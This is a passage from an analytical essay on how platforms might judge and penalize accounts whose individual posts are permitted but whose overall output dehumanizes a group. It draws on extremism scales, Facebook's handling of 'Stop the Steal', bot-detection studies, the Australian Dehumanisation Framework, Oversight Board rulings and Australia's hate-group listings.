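| 2: violent extremist | Serial or systematic dehumanization, frequent hate speech, isolated violence | Oath Keepers, Jihad Watch |
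| 3: terrorist | Promoting or carrying out physical violence | The Base, Islamic State |

The cue for the third row, that actors "serially or systematically dehumanize others", is the main difference between violent extremists and fringe groups. An actor can meet it without physical violence, by feeding an audience a sustained selection of information suggesting, for example, that a group is polluting society or deserves punishment for its members' crimes. The page of crime headlines could therefore be classified at the same level as the Oath Keepers, an American anti-government movement whose members have carried out armed patrols. Many people would find "violent extremist" a strange description of a website that has never mentioned violence except to condemn it, and a wrong classification at this level would do the owner a lot of damage.

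Risius and colleagues wrote that platforms would have to distinguish information campaigns from news commentary, partisan talk and fringe discourse, and they proposed doing so with the markers from the study of five anti-Muslim publishers. But the two papers, both co-written by Rita Jabri-Markwell, treat dog-whistling differently. Risius and colleagues listed it as ordinary partisan behavior, whereas the study counts neutral-seeming headlines that work as dog whistles as evidence of a campaign.

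How often an actor uses dog whistles could separate partisan talk from serial dehumanization. On that view, a politician who uses one now and then is a partisan, while a publisher who does little else is dehumanizing people serially. Risius and colleagues say that an actor can dehumanize a group through many cues without being explicit in any one of them. However, they leave the cut-off between levels to later statistical work, so it is unclear how many dog whistles are enough. A party that relied on them for a decade would be both partisan and serially dehumanizing.

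The scale used by Risius and colleagues measures distance from local norms, so a party can move down it by winning votes without changing what it says. They write that the leader of One Nation, an Australian party, presents immigrants and refugees as existential threats, and their table lists uniting against a group seen as an existential threat among the signs of violent extremism. Yet they put the party at level 0 because it won 10.27% of the Senate vote in Queensland in 2019. They say its lower national support would make it fringe in Australia as a whole.

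The researchers disagreed about adjusting for local norms. They give the example of a Ugandan minister who supported the death penalty for some homosexual acts. Without an adjustment, his words could put him at level 2. Some of the researchers would let platforms adjust if they published their reasons. The Australian Muslim Advocacy Network opposed any such adjustment for dehumanization, in any country. Its position is easier to defend if the aim is to estimate harm because, as the paper says, the targets of powerful mainstream speakers are in no less danger and may be in more.

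Risius and colleagues also showed the scale to more than 20 extremism researchers and campaigners, found through their own contacts. These experts placed QAnon anywhere from partisan to violent extremist, and incels at either fringe or violent extremist. QAnon is a loose conspiracy movement with both peaceful and violent followers, so the experts may have been thinking of different people. A classifier could still score individual pages within the movement. But if the experts would also disagree about a single page by two levels out of four, no amount of training data would give a platform a defensible threshold.

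### Facebook and "Stop the Steal"

Facebook had to make this distinction quickly in November 2020. On the night of the US presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump created a group called "Stop the Steal", which claimed that his opponents were stealing the election. It gained more than 300,000 members in 24 hours, and Facebook removed it on November 5. Offshoots replaced it, and some of the movement's supporters took part in the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

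BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports on an internal review that Facebook staff wrote after the attack. Staff had found it hard to tell a coordinated effort to delegitimize the election from "free expression by users who were afraid and confused". Facebook had concentrated on fake accounts and "inauthentic behavior", but the people involved were mostly real and saying what they believed. It also judged each group and page separately and removed one only when it had broken enough rules. Staff did not conclude that the groups formed a single movement until after the attack. They called the gap in the rules "coordinated authentic harm".

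The movement did look unusual compared with others. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, against 0.89% of all civic groups. More than 4% had at least five comments with white supremacist terms, against 0.13%. Part of the difference may come from size, because a busy group of 50,000 people will reach either threshold sooner than a quiet one of 50, but a gap of almost 50 to 1 is hard to explain that way.

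These figures are much better evidence about the movement than about any one group in it. Suppose a platform has 100,000 civic groups, of which 200 belong to a harmful movement, and flags every group with five pieces of violent content. At the rates above, it would flag 86 of the 200 and about 890 others, so about 9% of its flags would be correct. More than half of the movement's groups would not be flagged. If the platform acted against the whole movement, members of these unflagged groups would lose their group because of what people in other groups wrote.

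### Movements as "harmful communities"

Facebook has acted against whole movements. *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation reprinted by Fox Business, describes how the company restricted the Patriot Party, which far-right activists proposed after the Capitol attack. Facebook made the party's content harder to share, reduced the visibility of its groups and limited the accounts that recruited most members. Facebook's systems had detected a disproportionate amount of hate speech and incitement in discussions of the party, and its researchers had linked some promoters to armed groups. But founding a party did not break any rule. Larry Glenn, the treasurer of one such party, said that Facebook removed his colleagues' group even though they had deleted rule-breaking posts after it warned them.

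In April 2021 Facebook used a new policy on "coordinated social harm" against Querdenken, a German conspiracy movement. The company demoted the movement's posts and stopped many users from getting notifications about them. Facebook said Querdenken did not chronically violate its rules, and the movement officially preached nonviolence. German intelligence was watching it because police officers had been hurt at its protests.

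Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook, objected to "predictive, behavioral censorship" and doubted that it would do more good than harm. Users whom Facebook hadn't removed would never learn that it had intervened, so they couldn't appeal. A senior security official replied that the company would act only on compelling evidence that a close-knit group was linked to real-world harm and committed to breaking the rules. The official also admitted that a company could easily end up "picking and choosing". Some employees preferred to slow the spread of all viral posts, whatever their politics, which would have avoided choosing between groups.

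Facebook's staff judged the Patriot Party intervention a success because the party stopped growing. That shows the measures curbed its growth, but not whether it would have caused harm. Once a platform has suppressed a movement, it cannot observe what the movement would have done, so it cannot identify its false alarms. A system that acted on actor-level dehumanization scores would have the same problem unless it left a random sample of high-scoring accounts alone and monitored them, at some risk to the people those accounts target.

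### What coordination and bot signals can show

Facebook's review found that 137 accounts had invited 67% of the members of the biggest Stop the Steal groups. These "super-inviters" had each invited more than 500 people, coordinated in private chats and lied about where they were. This is good evidence that a small core drove the growth. The false locations are more suspicious than the invitations, since, as the staff pointed out, a human rights movement or an advertiser might recruit in much the same way. It's also hard to tell how unusual 67% is without the equivalent figure for ordinary fast-growing groups.

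Coordination detectors have performed worse on unfamiliar communities. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to distinguish state-run disinformation campaigns from legitimate Twitter communities by how their accounts coordinated each day. It scored an F1 of 0.98 on later activity from campaigns in its training data. On activity unlike its training data, the F1 fell to 0.71, mainly because of more false alarms. Legitimate political communities also coordinate, so the training data has to include enough of them for a detector to tell their coordination from a campaign's.

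Bot detection is a narrower task that tests only whether software runs an account. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two models on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One used only account history, such as age, follower counts and posting rates, and the other used only text. The history model scored a random bot above a random human 97.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.977), compared with 83.0% for the text model. Combining history and text raised this to 98.1%.

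The comparison favors account history for two reasons. First, the text model used twelve simple counts, such as the length of a profile description and the number of links in a single tweet, and ignored the meaning of the text. Second, the human accounts weren't typical. About 46% of them were verified, at a time when users couldn't buy verification, compared with 1% of the bots, and the human accounts were on average more than two and a half years older. A model trained on these accounts may have learned partly to recognize prominent ones. An ordinary person who joined last month to complain about Tarvians would have more in common with the bots than with these human accounts.

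Katyal then simulated a bot owner who cleans up tweets with a language model, using simple rules to change the text instead of an actual language model. The text model's AUC dropped from 0.842 to 0.785 on the test accounts, while the history model's stayed at 0.981 because it ignores text. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and Katyal knew of no public, hand-labeled collection of accounts run by language models. AI agents can now manage an account for months and build up a plausible history, so the advantage of account history may already be smaller than these figures suggest.

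Even a perfect bot detector would leave most of the original problem unsolved, because whether an account is automated doesn't show whether it dehumanizes anyone. A newspaper that posts its headlines automatically is technically a bot, while Jihad Watch has human editors. Many sincere people also write posts with AI help. Automation does matter when one person uses hundreds of accounts to make a view look popular, because the platform can then treat the accounts as one actor and act on the deception, whatever the posts are about.

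### Quoting hate and using it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as one does when quoting someone else. Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models of the time often missed this distinction and so flagged people arguing against hate speech and misinformation. Prompts that explained the difference reduced the errors. The 2026 models discussed earlier still raised false alarms on counter-speech.

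Exempting all quotations would be too generous, because campaigners quote people too, as the anti-Muslim publishers did. A better test is whom the quotation is meant to make look bad. When the Tarvian woman reposts an insult, she wants readers to think badly of the person who sent it, whereas the campaigner who quotes a Tarvian councillor saying "We are here to stay" wants them to think badly of Tarvians. A language model can judge this from a single post if the poster adds a comment, but often can't without one.

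Reading the rest of the account helps in those cases. Someone who has objected to anti-Tarvian abuse fifty times is very unlikely to endorse it the next time. This is one of the few cases where judging a whole account makes a false alarm less likely. Reading the whole account also helps with satire, where, as Young says, courts and moderators have to work out whether the author is promoting prejudice or ridiculing it. But some people use irony to keep the answer unclear, and reading more of their jokes may not settle it.

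### Neutral rules and unequal results

Any rule against dehumanizing campaigns will probably affect some parties more than others, even if a platform applies it fairly. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended 4.4 times as often as users who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. A neutral policy against misinformation could therefore also have produced a difference in suspensions, so the difference alone is not evidence of bias.

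A modest difference in average hostility between two political sides can produce a large difference in how often their accounts are flagged. Suppose both sides' hostility scores follow the same bell curve, except that one side's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the lower average, the platform flags 2.3% of one side and 6.7% of the other, about three times as many. If the platform raises the threshold to three standard deviations to avoid mistakes, it flags 0.13% and 0.62%, almost five times as many, so it will look more biased even though it is being more cautious.

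This doesn't show that a platform is unbiased, since a classifier that misreads one side's slang would also flag that side more. Mosleh and colleagues' use of Republican raters suggests a way to check. A platform could hide who wrote each post, have supporters of each party label the same posts, and see whether the gap remains when it uses only labels from the side it flags more often. The gap might well remain for dehumanization of immigrants, since conservatives used more dehumanizing metaphors about them than liberals did in the tweets Mendelsohn and Budak studied. The result would also depend on which targets the rule protects.

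### Criticism of an ideology and hostility to a people

The Australian "dehumanisation framework", which Jabri-Markwell helped to draft, is a standard for handling complaints, mainly in public institutions, and it covers the targets of speech in detail. In September 2026 the country's university regulator proposed that every university have a formal definition of antisemitism, and it planned to add separate ones for Islamophobia and for racism against First Nations people. Briskman, Jabri-Markwell and colleagues (2026), in *Could a "dehumanisation" standard offer a fairer way for universities*, argue for a single test that applies to everyone: whether conduct dehumanizes people because of a protected attribute. They report that 380 scholars signed a submission proposing it.

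Jabri-Markwell, in *A guide to the Dehumanisation Framework*, gives twelve principles. Speech dehumanizes a group if, because of a protected attribute, it portrays the members as:

- animals, filth, disease, objects, machines or supernatural beings such as demons
- polluting or weakening society
- unable to feel, reason or think independently
- a uniform threat, whether open or hidden
- jointly responsible for real or alleged crimes by individual members
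- criminal, dangerous, violent or evil by nature
- unable to love or care for their own children
- predators on children, old people or others who are vulnerable
- undeserving of empathy for past suffering
- primitive, inferior or less capable of achievement
- reducible to a racial category, with ideas of purity or rank
- unfit for public life, so that others should exclude or expel them

This list comes much closer than Meta's rule to covering the page of crime headlines, because it includes collective responsibility and inherent criminality, but it also comes closer to covering partisan talk. The last principle would clearly apply to a party that wants to expel a religious minority, but not to a partisan who wants lower immigration for economic reasons. Many people fall between these cases, wanting lower immigration because they think a certain group doesn't fit in.

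The framework protects speech directed against governments, militaries, states, and political ideologies and their adherents. Jabri-Markwell's reasons are political communication, human rights advocacy and academic freedom. There is a good case for this protection, because people whose relatives an army has killed need to be able to describe in harsh terms what it did. Open Forum's *Dehumanisation* (2025) also points out that criticism of the Taliban is not Islamophobia.

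The exemption causes problems when people use the name of an ideology to refer to a people. Australian Jewish News' *Framework under scrutiny* reports that in 2026 a lawyer for seven Jewish organizations questioned Jabri-Markwell about the exemption before a royal commission on antisemitism. He cited evidence that 77% of Jewish Australians identify as Zionist, and the case of a woman who wrote that her housemates had evicted her for being one, although she supported a two-state solution and criticized the Israeli government. He asked whether institutions could allow people to dehumanize someone like her, and Jabri-Markwell answered that people could speak about Zionism "with disgust and fury". The lawyer argued that propagandists had long attacked Jews under political names such as "Bolshevik". Jabri-Markwell disagreed, saying that Nazi propaganda had named Jews explicitly, and that Palestinians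 and Lebanese people had to be able to speak about genocide, apartheid and occupation.

The Advocacy Network's 2026 submission, which opposes a ban on the slogan "globalise the intifada", concedes that anger at Zionism can stigmatize Jews who see it as part of their identity. It calls this an unfortunate indirect consequence and says that criminal law should look at the speaker's intent. Open Forum's article describes the framework as focusing on "impact, not intent". The two positions are compatible, because a criminal offense needs stricter proof than a university complaint. But the network's case against hostile publishers relies heavily on how their readers respond. If intent were the standard there too, whoever runs the page of crime headlines could say they were only reporting the news.

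An exemption for ideologies could also help the publishers the network worries about most. The counter-jihad movement presents Islam as a political program, and the submission quotes a commentator who calls Islam "an ideology that is producing extremists". The framework protects people for their religion, so it presumably would not allow that defense. But someone still has to decide in each case whether a speaker means the doctrine or the people.

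In *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to 'Zionist'* (2024), Meta said it would continue to allow criticism of an ideology's followers, but would treat a political term as a reference to a protected group when people use it as one. It would therefore remove posts that compare "Zionists" to vermin, call for physical harm to them or claim that they run the world, unless the post is explicitly about the political movement. It left claims such as "Zionists are war criminals" for its Oversight Board. IFEX (2024) published a statement by rights groups who expected the change to conflate Zionism with Jewish or Israeli identity. Australian Jewish News reported that an Australian judge refused to settle how a Sydney academic's statements should be read without evidence of how a reasonable Jewish reader would understand them.

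Aggregate harm is already part of this dispute. In *Antisemitism or anti-Zionism*, Bacon criticizes a proposal to teach police that protest slogans which seem lawful individually can become unlawful intimidation through repetition, and calls this notion of "cumulative harm" dangerous. The proposal relies on much the same reasoning as the argument against a year of crime headlines. Someone could accept that reasoning for the headlines but reject it for the slogans because the headlines attack a people and the slogans attack an ideology. The outcome would then depend entirely on whether the ideology is a proxy for a people.

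A platform can get some evidence of whether an account uses "Zionist" to mean a political movement or to mean Jews by collecting every use and checking whom the author applies it to. If the targets are ministers, soldiers, lobbyists and people who have publicly defended Israeli policy, the author probably means the movement. If they include a synagogue choir, a kosher bakery and a stranger with a Jewish surname, the author means Jews. The same check works for an account that writes "Islamist" about a woman whose only known act is to wear a headscarf. It requires a fair number of uses with identifiable targets, which many accounts never provide because they talk only about "Zionists" or "Islamists" in general.

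## Acting on an actor's score

Suppose reviewers have read 100 random posts from a page about Tarvians and judged 30 of them dehumanizing, although no single post clearly breaks a rule. The platform has to decide what to do about the page. Wrongly acting against the page would harm its owner far more than wrongly deleting one post, because the owner could lose an audience and an income.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

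When campaigners are rare, most of the accounts that software flags are harmless, so a high score should only lead to a person reviewing the account. The scale below follows fairly directly from the error rates, though no large platform seems to publish one like it for actors whose posts are all permitted.

| Step | Evidence it should need | Who should hear an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A high score from software | Nobody, since the owner has lost nothing |
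| Warning that shows the pattern | Two reviewers' reading of about 100 random posts | A reviewer who had no part in the decision |
| Reduced reach | The same pattern in new posts after the warning | The same, then an outside body |
| Loss of advertising income | A pattern that persists and is unusual for the subject | The same, then an outside body |
| Suspension | Posts that break a rule, or deception such as fake accounts | An outside body, then a court |

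The warning comes before the account loses any reach so that the owner can answer it. The owner's response also helps show whether the pattern is deliberate, since an owner who starts reporting acquittals may only have been careless, while one who changes nothing is at least continuing by choice.

The order of the next two steps is debatable. Taking away advertising income leaves every post in place and removes the motive of an owner who publishes frightening stories only for clicks. But it hurts a full-time publisher much more than a hobbyist. Suspension should require rule-breaking posts or deception because it also removes the posts nobody objects to, which are 70 of every 100 on this page.

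Reviewers need to read a fair number of posts. Suppose a platform warns owners when at least a tenth of a random sample is dehumanizing. The terrorism reporter, 2% of whose posts are truly dehumanizing, would reach that level about 6% of the time if reviewers read 20 posts, and about one time in 30,000 if they read 100. These figures account only for sampling error. If reviewers mistake the reporter's quotations from extremists for the reporter's own views, reading more posts won't correct that mistake.

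Meta probably reads far fewer posts. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the process in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its ruling on a banned Instagram account. When users report an account, Meta checks its profile picture, name, strike history and "a limited number of recent posts". If that means ten posts, and 5% of the account's posts are dehumanizing, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten are.

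The Council of the European Union's text of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about lost visibility, lost payments or a suspension. The platform can't leave the answer to software alone, because qualified staff must supervise it. Users can then appeal to a certified outside body, which charges them little or nothing. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees. But the decision doesn't bind the platform, and it can take 90 days, or 180 in a complex case. A news page that loses its reach at the start of an election campaign could win its case long after the vote. The smallest platforms are exempt from these duties.

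### Showing the owner the pattern

When a platform punishes an account for a pattern across 400 permitted posts, the owner has no way to know what was wrong with them together, whereas an owner who receives a notice about one post can reread it. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about the Instagram case. The Board's announcement left out what the posts contained, and SMEX said this made it difficult to evaluate whether the ban was justified.

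The Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons for demotion, lost payments and suspension alike. It must give the facts the platform relied on, explain any use of software in the decision, and be specific enough for the user to appeal. For the Tarvian page, a usable statement might look like this:

> From January to June, your page published 400 posts, and 310 of them reported crimes. The suspect was Tarvian in 290 of those (94%). Over the same months, four local newspapers reported 1,200 crimes, and the suspect was Tarvian in 96 (8%). Twelve of the Tarvians whose arrests you reported were later acquitted, and you reported none of the acquittals. The full list of posts and court outcomes is attached.

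The owner can check every figure in this notice, but could not check a classifier score of 0.87. The owner can also dispute what the figures mean, for example by explaining that the page exists to follow the trial of one gang, or that the four newspapers cover a different part of town. A reviewer should be ready to accept such explanations, because some of them will be right.

The attachment should list all 400 posts with the reviewers' judgments. Sending only the worst twenty would repeat the problem with the Australian network's submission, whose selection of examples could have made almost any large newspaper look hostile. Publishing exact thresholds would help a campaigner stay just below them, but the Oversight Board wants companies to publish the thresholds for escalating penalties, arguing that users have a right to clear rules.

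Many of the more than 750 public comments on the Instagram case came from people who said Meta had banned them without an explanation or rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show why notices matter, but not how often this happens, because most people who write to the Board about bans feel wronged. The Board sensibly recommends giving users a downloadable record of their violations and appeals that they can still open after a ban. It also suggests letting them mark an appeal as, for example, news reporting or satire. It notes that an appeal is useless if the same software repeats the decision with the same inputs.

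### Rules that already judge conduct over time

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they are and, where possible, what the user intended. The first two factors correspond to the count and the share in an actor-level score. But only manifestly illegal posts count, so a true headline about an arrest does not increase either figure.

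Strike systems have the same limit. When Meta removes a post that breaks its rules, it may add a strike to the account, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings a warning, and later ones bring restrictions and finally a permanent ban. Meta can also ban an account at once for a single "egregious" violation, such as a credible threat to kill someone. The Oversight Board found Meta's published explanations of this system contradictory. Users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes according to one page, and after ten according to another.

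The intermediate penalties are also weak. On Instagram, Meta's main restriction before a ban is blocking the account from broadcasting live. The banned user in the Board's case had received ten restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, and could still publish ordinary posts throughout. The Board suggested making such accounts temporarily read-only. A platform acting on actor-level scores would need penalties like this even more, since its only other choices would be to do almost nothing or to ban the account.

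YouTube's rules come closest to covering an actor whose every post is permitted. In December 2019 it said that channels that repeatedly came close to breaking its harassment rules would lose their advertising income, even if no single video broke them. Its hate-speech policy allows penalties, in rare cases, for repeated abuse of a group across several uploads. But the harassment rule concerns attacks on individuals, and both rules depend on abuse, which might not include three hundred sober reports of real arrests.

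Under its policy on dangerous organizations, Meta judges an organization by what it does on and off the platform, giving most weight to its ties to violence, and can then remove its members whatever they post. The policy could in principle apply to a publisher with no record of violations. It didn't apply to Jihad Watch, because Facebook had not listed the site's parent organization when Abdalla and colleagues did their study.

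| Rule | What counts | Could it reach an actor whose every post is permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 23, Digital Services Act | Manifestly illegal posts | No |
| Meta's strikes | Posts that break Meta's rules | No |
| Meta's immediate bans | One extreme violation | No |
| YouTube's pattern rules | Repeated abuse, including near-violations | Yes, if the posts are abusive |
| Meta's dangerous organizations policy | An organization's conduct on and off the platform | Yes, once Meta has listed the organization |

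### The Oversight Board on accumulated harm

Before using any of these rules, a platform should check that the posts are in fact permitted. In December 2021 a Facebook page posted an edited cartoon that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 moderators passed it, apparently because they thought the rule required an explicit comparison. Meta eventually removed the post, and the Oversight Board ruled that the original decision to leave it up was wrong. Some actors have clean records only because nobody has recognized their implicit violations, and post-level rules would be enough to deal with them.

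The Oversight Board's main argument about accumulated harm is in its 2021 ruling *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*. A Dutch user had posted a 17-second video of a child meeting two white adults in blackface, dressed as Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a servant in the Dutch Saint Nicholas festival. Fewer than 1,000 people saw it, and the Board accepted that the user meant no harm. Facebook removed the video under its rule against blackface, and a majority of the Board agreed, reasoning that allowing such posts to accumulate would create a degrading environment for Black people and make violence against them easier to tolerate. The majority cited the Dutch children's ombudsman, who had found that portrayals of Zwarte Piet can contribute to bullying and exclusion of Black children. It also thought that warning labels or reduced distribution would not have been enough.

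A minority of the Board disagreed. They saw no demonstrated causal link between this video and the harm, and they expected the rule to discourage harmless expression. They also argued that cumulative harm is hard to tell apart from offense, which is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech.

A later ruling in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, quotes the same reasoning from an earlier case about a post that used a slur against Azerbaijanis. In both cases the accumulating posts come from many people, and each post broke a written rule. The argument therefore supports strict rules for single posts but doesn't directly justify penalizing one actor for permitted posts. The majority also counted it in the rule's favor that moderators would not have to judge each user's intent. Judging an actor's whole output is the kind of case-by-case inquiry they wanted to avoid.

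The case for acting against a single publisher is stronger in another way. The Dutch parent lost a family video because of what thousands of other people might post. A page with 300 headlines and 20,000 followers posted all of those headlines itself, so a penalty would at least fall on the person responsible. The minority's objection about causation still applies, since nobody has measured how much such headlines change readers' views.

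In its first case about an account ban, the Instagram case of June 2026, the Board upheld the ban mainly because two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The user's earlier strikes were relevant but not decisive. The Board hasn't yet ruled on an account whose posts were all permitted, but it criticized Meta for reviewing the posts about the journalist together only after she complained to Meta employees she knew.

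### Australia's list of hate groups

In January 2026, after a terrorist attack at Bondi in Sydney, Australia gave its government the power to ban organizations as "prohibited hate groups". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Prohibited Hate Groups*, a group must have engaged in, planned, assisted or advocated a hate crime, and the ban must be reasonably necessary to protect the community from social, psychological, physical or economic harm. The head of the domestic intelligence agency must recommend that the government consider the group. The minister responsible for the federal police must then get the attorney-general's written agreement and have the leader of the opposition briefed.

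The second test is about as wide as aggregate harm, but the first would exclude a page that only reported real crimes. The boundary is somewhat unclear, though. *Hate crime laws may have unseen consequences* (2026) explains that inciting racial hatred is still relevant to banning a group, even though the government dropped it as a proposed offense after both the conservative opposition and the Greens objected. It could conceivably be easier to ban a hostile publisher as a group than to prosecute its editor.

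The government listed Hizb ut-Tahrir, an international Islamist organization, on March 6, 2026, and later listed White Australia, a neo-Nazi group. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the neo-Nazis had announced in January that they were disbanding. It also reports that the minister named three organizations they had operated as. The government treated the three as one actor, as a platform has to do with a person who runs several pages.

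The consequences of a listing are far heavier than anything a platform can impose. The minister, Tony Burke, wrote in *‘WHITE AUSTRALIA' LISTED AS A PROHIBITED HATE GROUP* that joining, funding, recruiting for or supporting the group is now a crime. A listing continues indefinitely unless the minister reverses it, according to Australian National Security's *Listed prohibited hate groups*, whereas a strike on Facebook expires after a year. J-Wire's *Neo-Nazis lose court bid for stay on hate group listing* (2026) reported in June that the High Court had refused to suspend the law for the group while the group challenged the power to list. The challenge was still open in September, when the Australian blog post *The Nazi and the Constitution* (Bakchos, 2026) called it a major test of the rule of law.

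### What happens to the audience

Whether removing an actor reduces harm depends on what its followers do next. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked at Meta, studied six cases in which Facebook had removed several hundred core members of a banned hate organization at once. They tracked 26,359 people, a tenth of those who had recently viewed or engaged with the removed members' posts, daily for 44 days. Because the removals happened at different times, they could compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that hadn't yet.

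After a removal, people saw about 10% fewer hateful posts per day, a drop of nearly half a post from an average of 4.9. The drop remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members. Across the full audiences, it comes to somewhat under 130,000 fewer views of hateful posts a day. People also wrote slightly fewer hateful comments, but they wrote less overall, so the hateful share didn't change.

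The average combines two opposite reactions. People who had seen little of the organization's material saw and produced less hate, while the quarter of viewers who had seen the most saw and produced more at first. In a longer dataset of 73 days, this backlash faded and then reversed.

The study provides little evidence about borderline publishers. Facebook's investigators had gathered evidence that the removed people belonged to banned organizations, and a page of crime headlines has no such membership to uncover. The researchers also measured hate mainly with Facebook's own classifier and checked it with a list of slurs and related phrases. If the audience had switched from slurs to selective crime stories, both measures would have shown an improvement. The results come from only six removals, and the last audience served only as a comparison in the main analysis. Meta couldn't share the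 individual data, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

Reduced reach has better outside evidence. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two large forums that Reddit "quarantined". A quarantined forum stays open, but it disappears from search results and recommendations, and visitors have to click through a warning. TheRedPill was hostile to feminism, and The_Donald supported Donald Trump and was known for racist posts. The study used more than 85 million posts and compared each forum with 100 others. The number of new users fell by 79.5% at TheRedPill and 58% at The_Donald. Existing members posted about half as much at TheRedPill and about as much as before at The_Donald. The level of misogynistic or racist language changed little in either forum.

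Whether limiting a hostile page's reach will work depends on which harm it is meant to reduce. If the page does most of its damage by persuading people who haven't made up their minds, keeping newcomers away could prevent much of that damage, but reduced reach will do little if the danger comes from a few committed readers.

Some people also move elsewhere. After Reddit banned the anti-Black forum CoonTown in 2015, many of its users turned up in The_Donald, where their posting more than doubled. The banned Instagram user kept posting on other companies' platforms, though to a much smaller audience. Thomas and Wahedi couldn't observe such moves from inside Facebook, but they cite work by Mitts which found that banned organizations can regroup on other platforms. They argue that the backlash suggests the most devoted followers had nowhere else to go immediately, but those followers could have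 been angry on Facebook and joined a new channel in the same week. A ban also wouldn't remove articles from a publisher's own website.

### Objections on free expression

Acting on an actor's pattern of posts would penalize people whose every post is lawful and permitted. Platforms already restrict lawful speech, and in the Zwarte Piet case the Oversight Board said that human rights law would stop a state from generally banning blackface but would let a company do so. The company has to explain in advance why it goes further than a state may, so a platform shouldn't penalize patterns under a rule it hasn't published. It can also stop recommending a page without deleting anything, though for a small page that gets nearly all its readers from recommendations, the effect is almost the same as deletion.

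If a score uses followers, replies or reposts, a platform can also end up penalizing people for their associations, such as a reporter who covers extremists. A platform can avoid this by basing any penalty only on what the actor published. Australian law penalizes association by making membership of a listed group an offense. To use the defense, members must prove that they took all reasonable steps to leave once they knew about the ban.

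Software wrongly flags many posts in which minority and dissident writers quote abuse or reclaim slurs, and opponents can file complaints against these writers in bulk. Article 23 addresses bulk complaints by requiring platforms to suspend complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Wrong flags are harder to address because people who become afraid to post don't appeal. A platform could at least check whether accounts it warned by mistake post less afterwards.

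Jabri-Markwell's framework asks decision-makers to give reasons and to prefer education, warnings and dialogue where appropriate. It would leave complaints that fall short of dehumanization to a judge, who can hear witnesses and consider whether the speech was in the public interest. This is a good model for disputed cases, but it is far too slow for thousands of pages.

Governments might find a system that scores actors very useful, since an official could press a platform to lower the threshold for one movement or to hand over its list of high scorers. The debate over Australia's hate group law shows how uncertain the limits of such a law can be. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The New Federal Hate Group Laws*, an article critical of the law, recounts a television interview in which a journalist asked the attorney-general three times whether it could apply to groups that accuse Israel of genocide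 or apartheid if Jewish Australians felt intimidated as a result. She didn't answer directly. A platform can't stop a government from passing such a law, but it can tell users when a government has asked for a review of their account and publish how many accounts it disabled after such requests, as the Oversight Board recommends.

### Testing the system before it is used

Before a score leads to any penalty, the platform should test it on posts from a period that wasn't used to build it. The platform first settles on the model, the threshold and the definition of harm. It then chooses actors who were not in the training data, including town newspapers, terrorism reporters and people who repost the abuse they receive. It scores their posts from January to June and takes no action. Reviewers who can't see the scores then judge random samples of the same actors' posts from July to December.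 The platform should check whether the score predicts these judgments better than a crude ranking does, such as the number of posts each actor had removed in the first half of the year. If it doesn't, the platform has no reason to use the score.

The period has to be silent, with no penalties applied, because a penalty would change the outcome. An actor that loses reach in July gets fewer hostile replies in August, and a team that measures harm by replies might conclude that the score was wrong.

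An audit for political bias should compare how often the system wrongly flags harmless accounts on each side. Comparing all flags isn't enough, since the sides may differ in how often they break a neutral rule. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts on one side and 3% on the other. Auditors would need about 770 harmless accounts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Reading 100 posts from each account, at half a minute per post, would take about 1,300 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

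Audits by target group will be less precise. A platform may know of only ten real campaigns against a small minority. If the system catches eight, its true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, a range too wide to show whether that minority gets the same protection as others. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their software's accuracy and the number of suspensions under Article 23, and the Oversight Board wants figures on bans by region and language. Neither set of figures has to include error rates by target group or political side, so a platform would have to publish those voluntarily.
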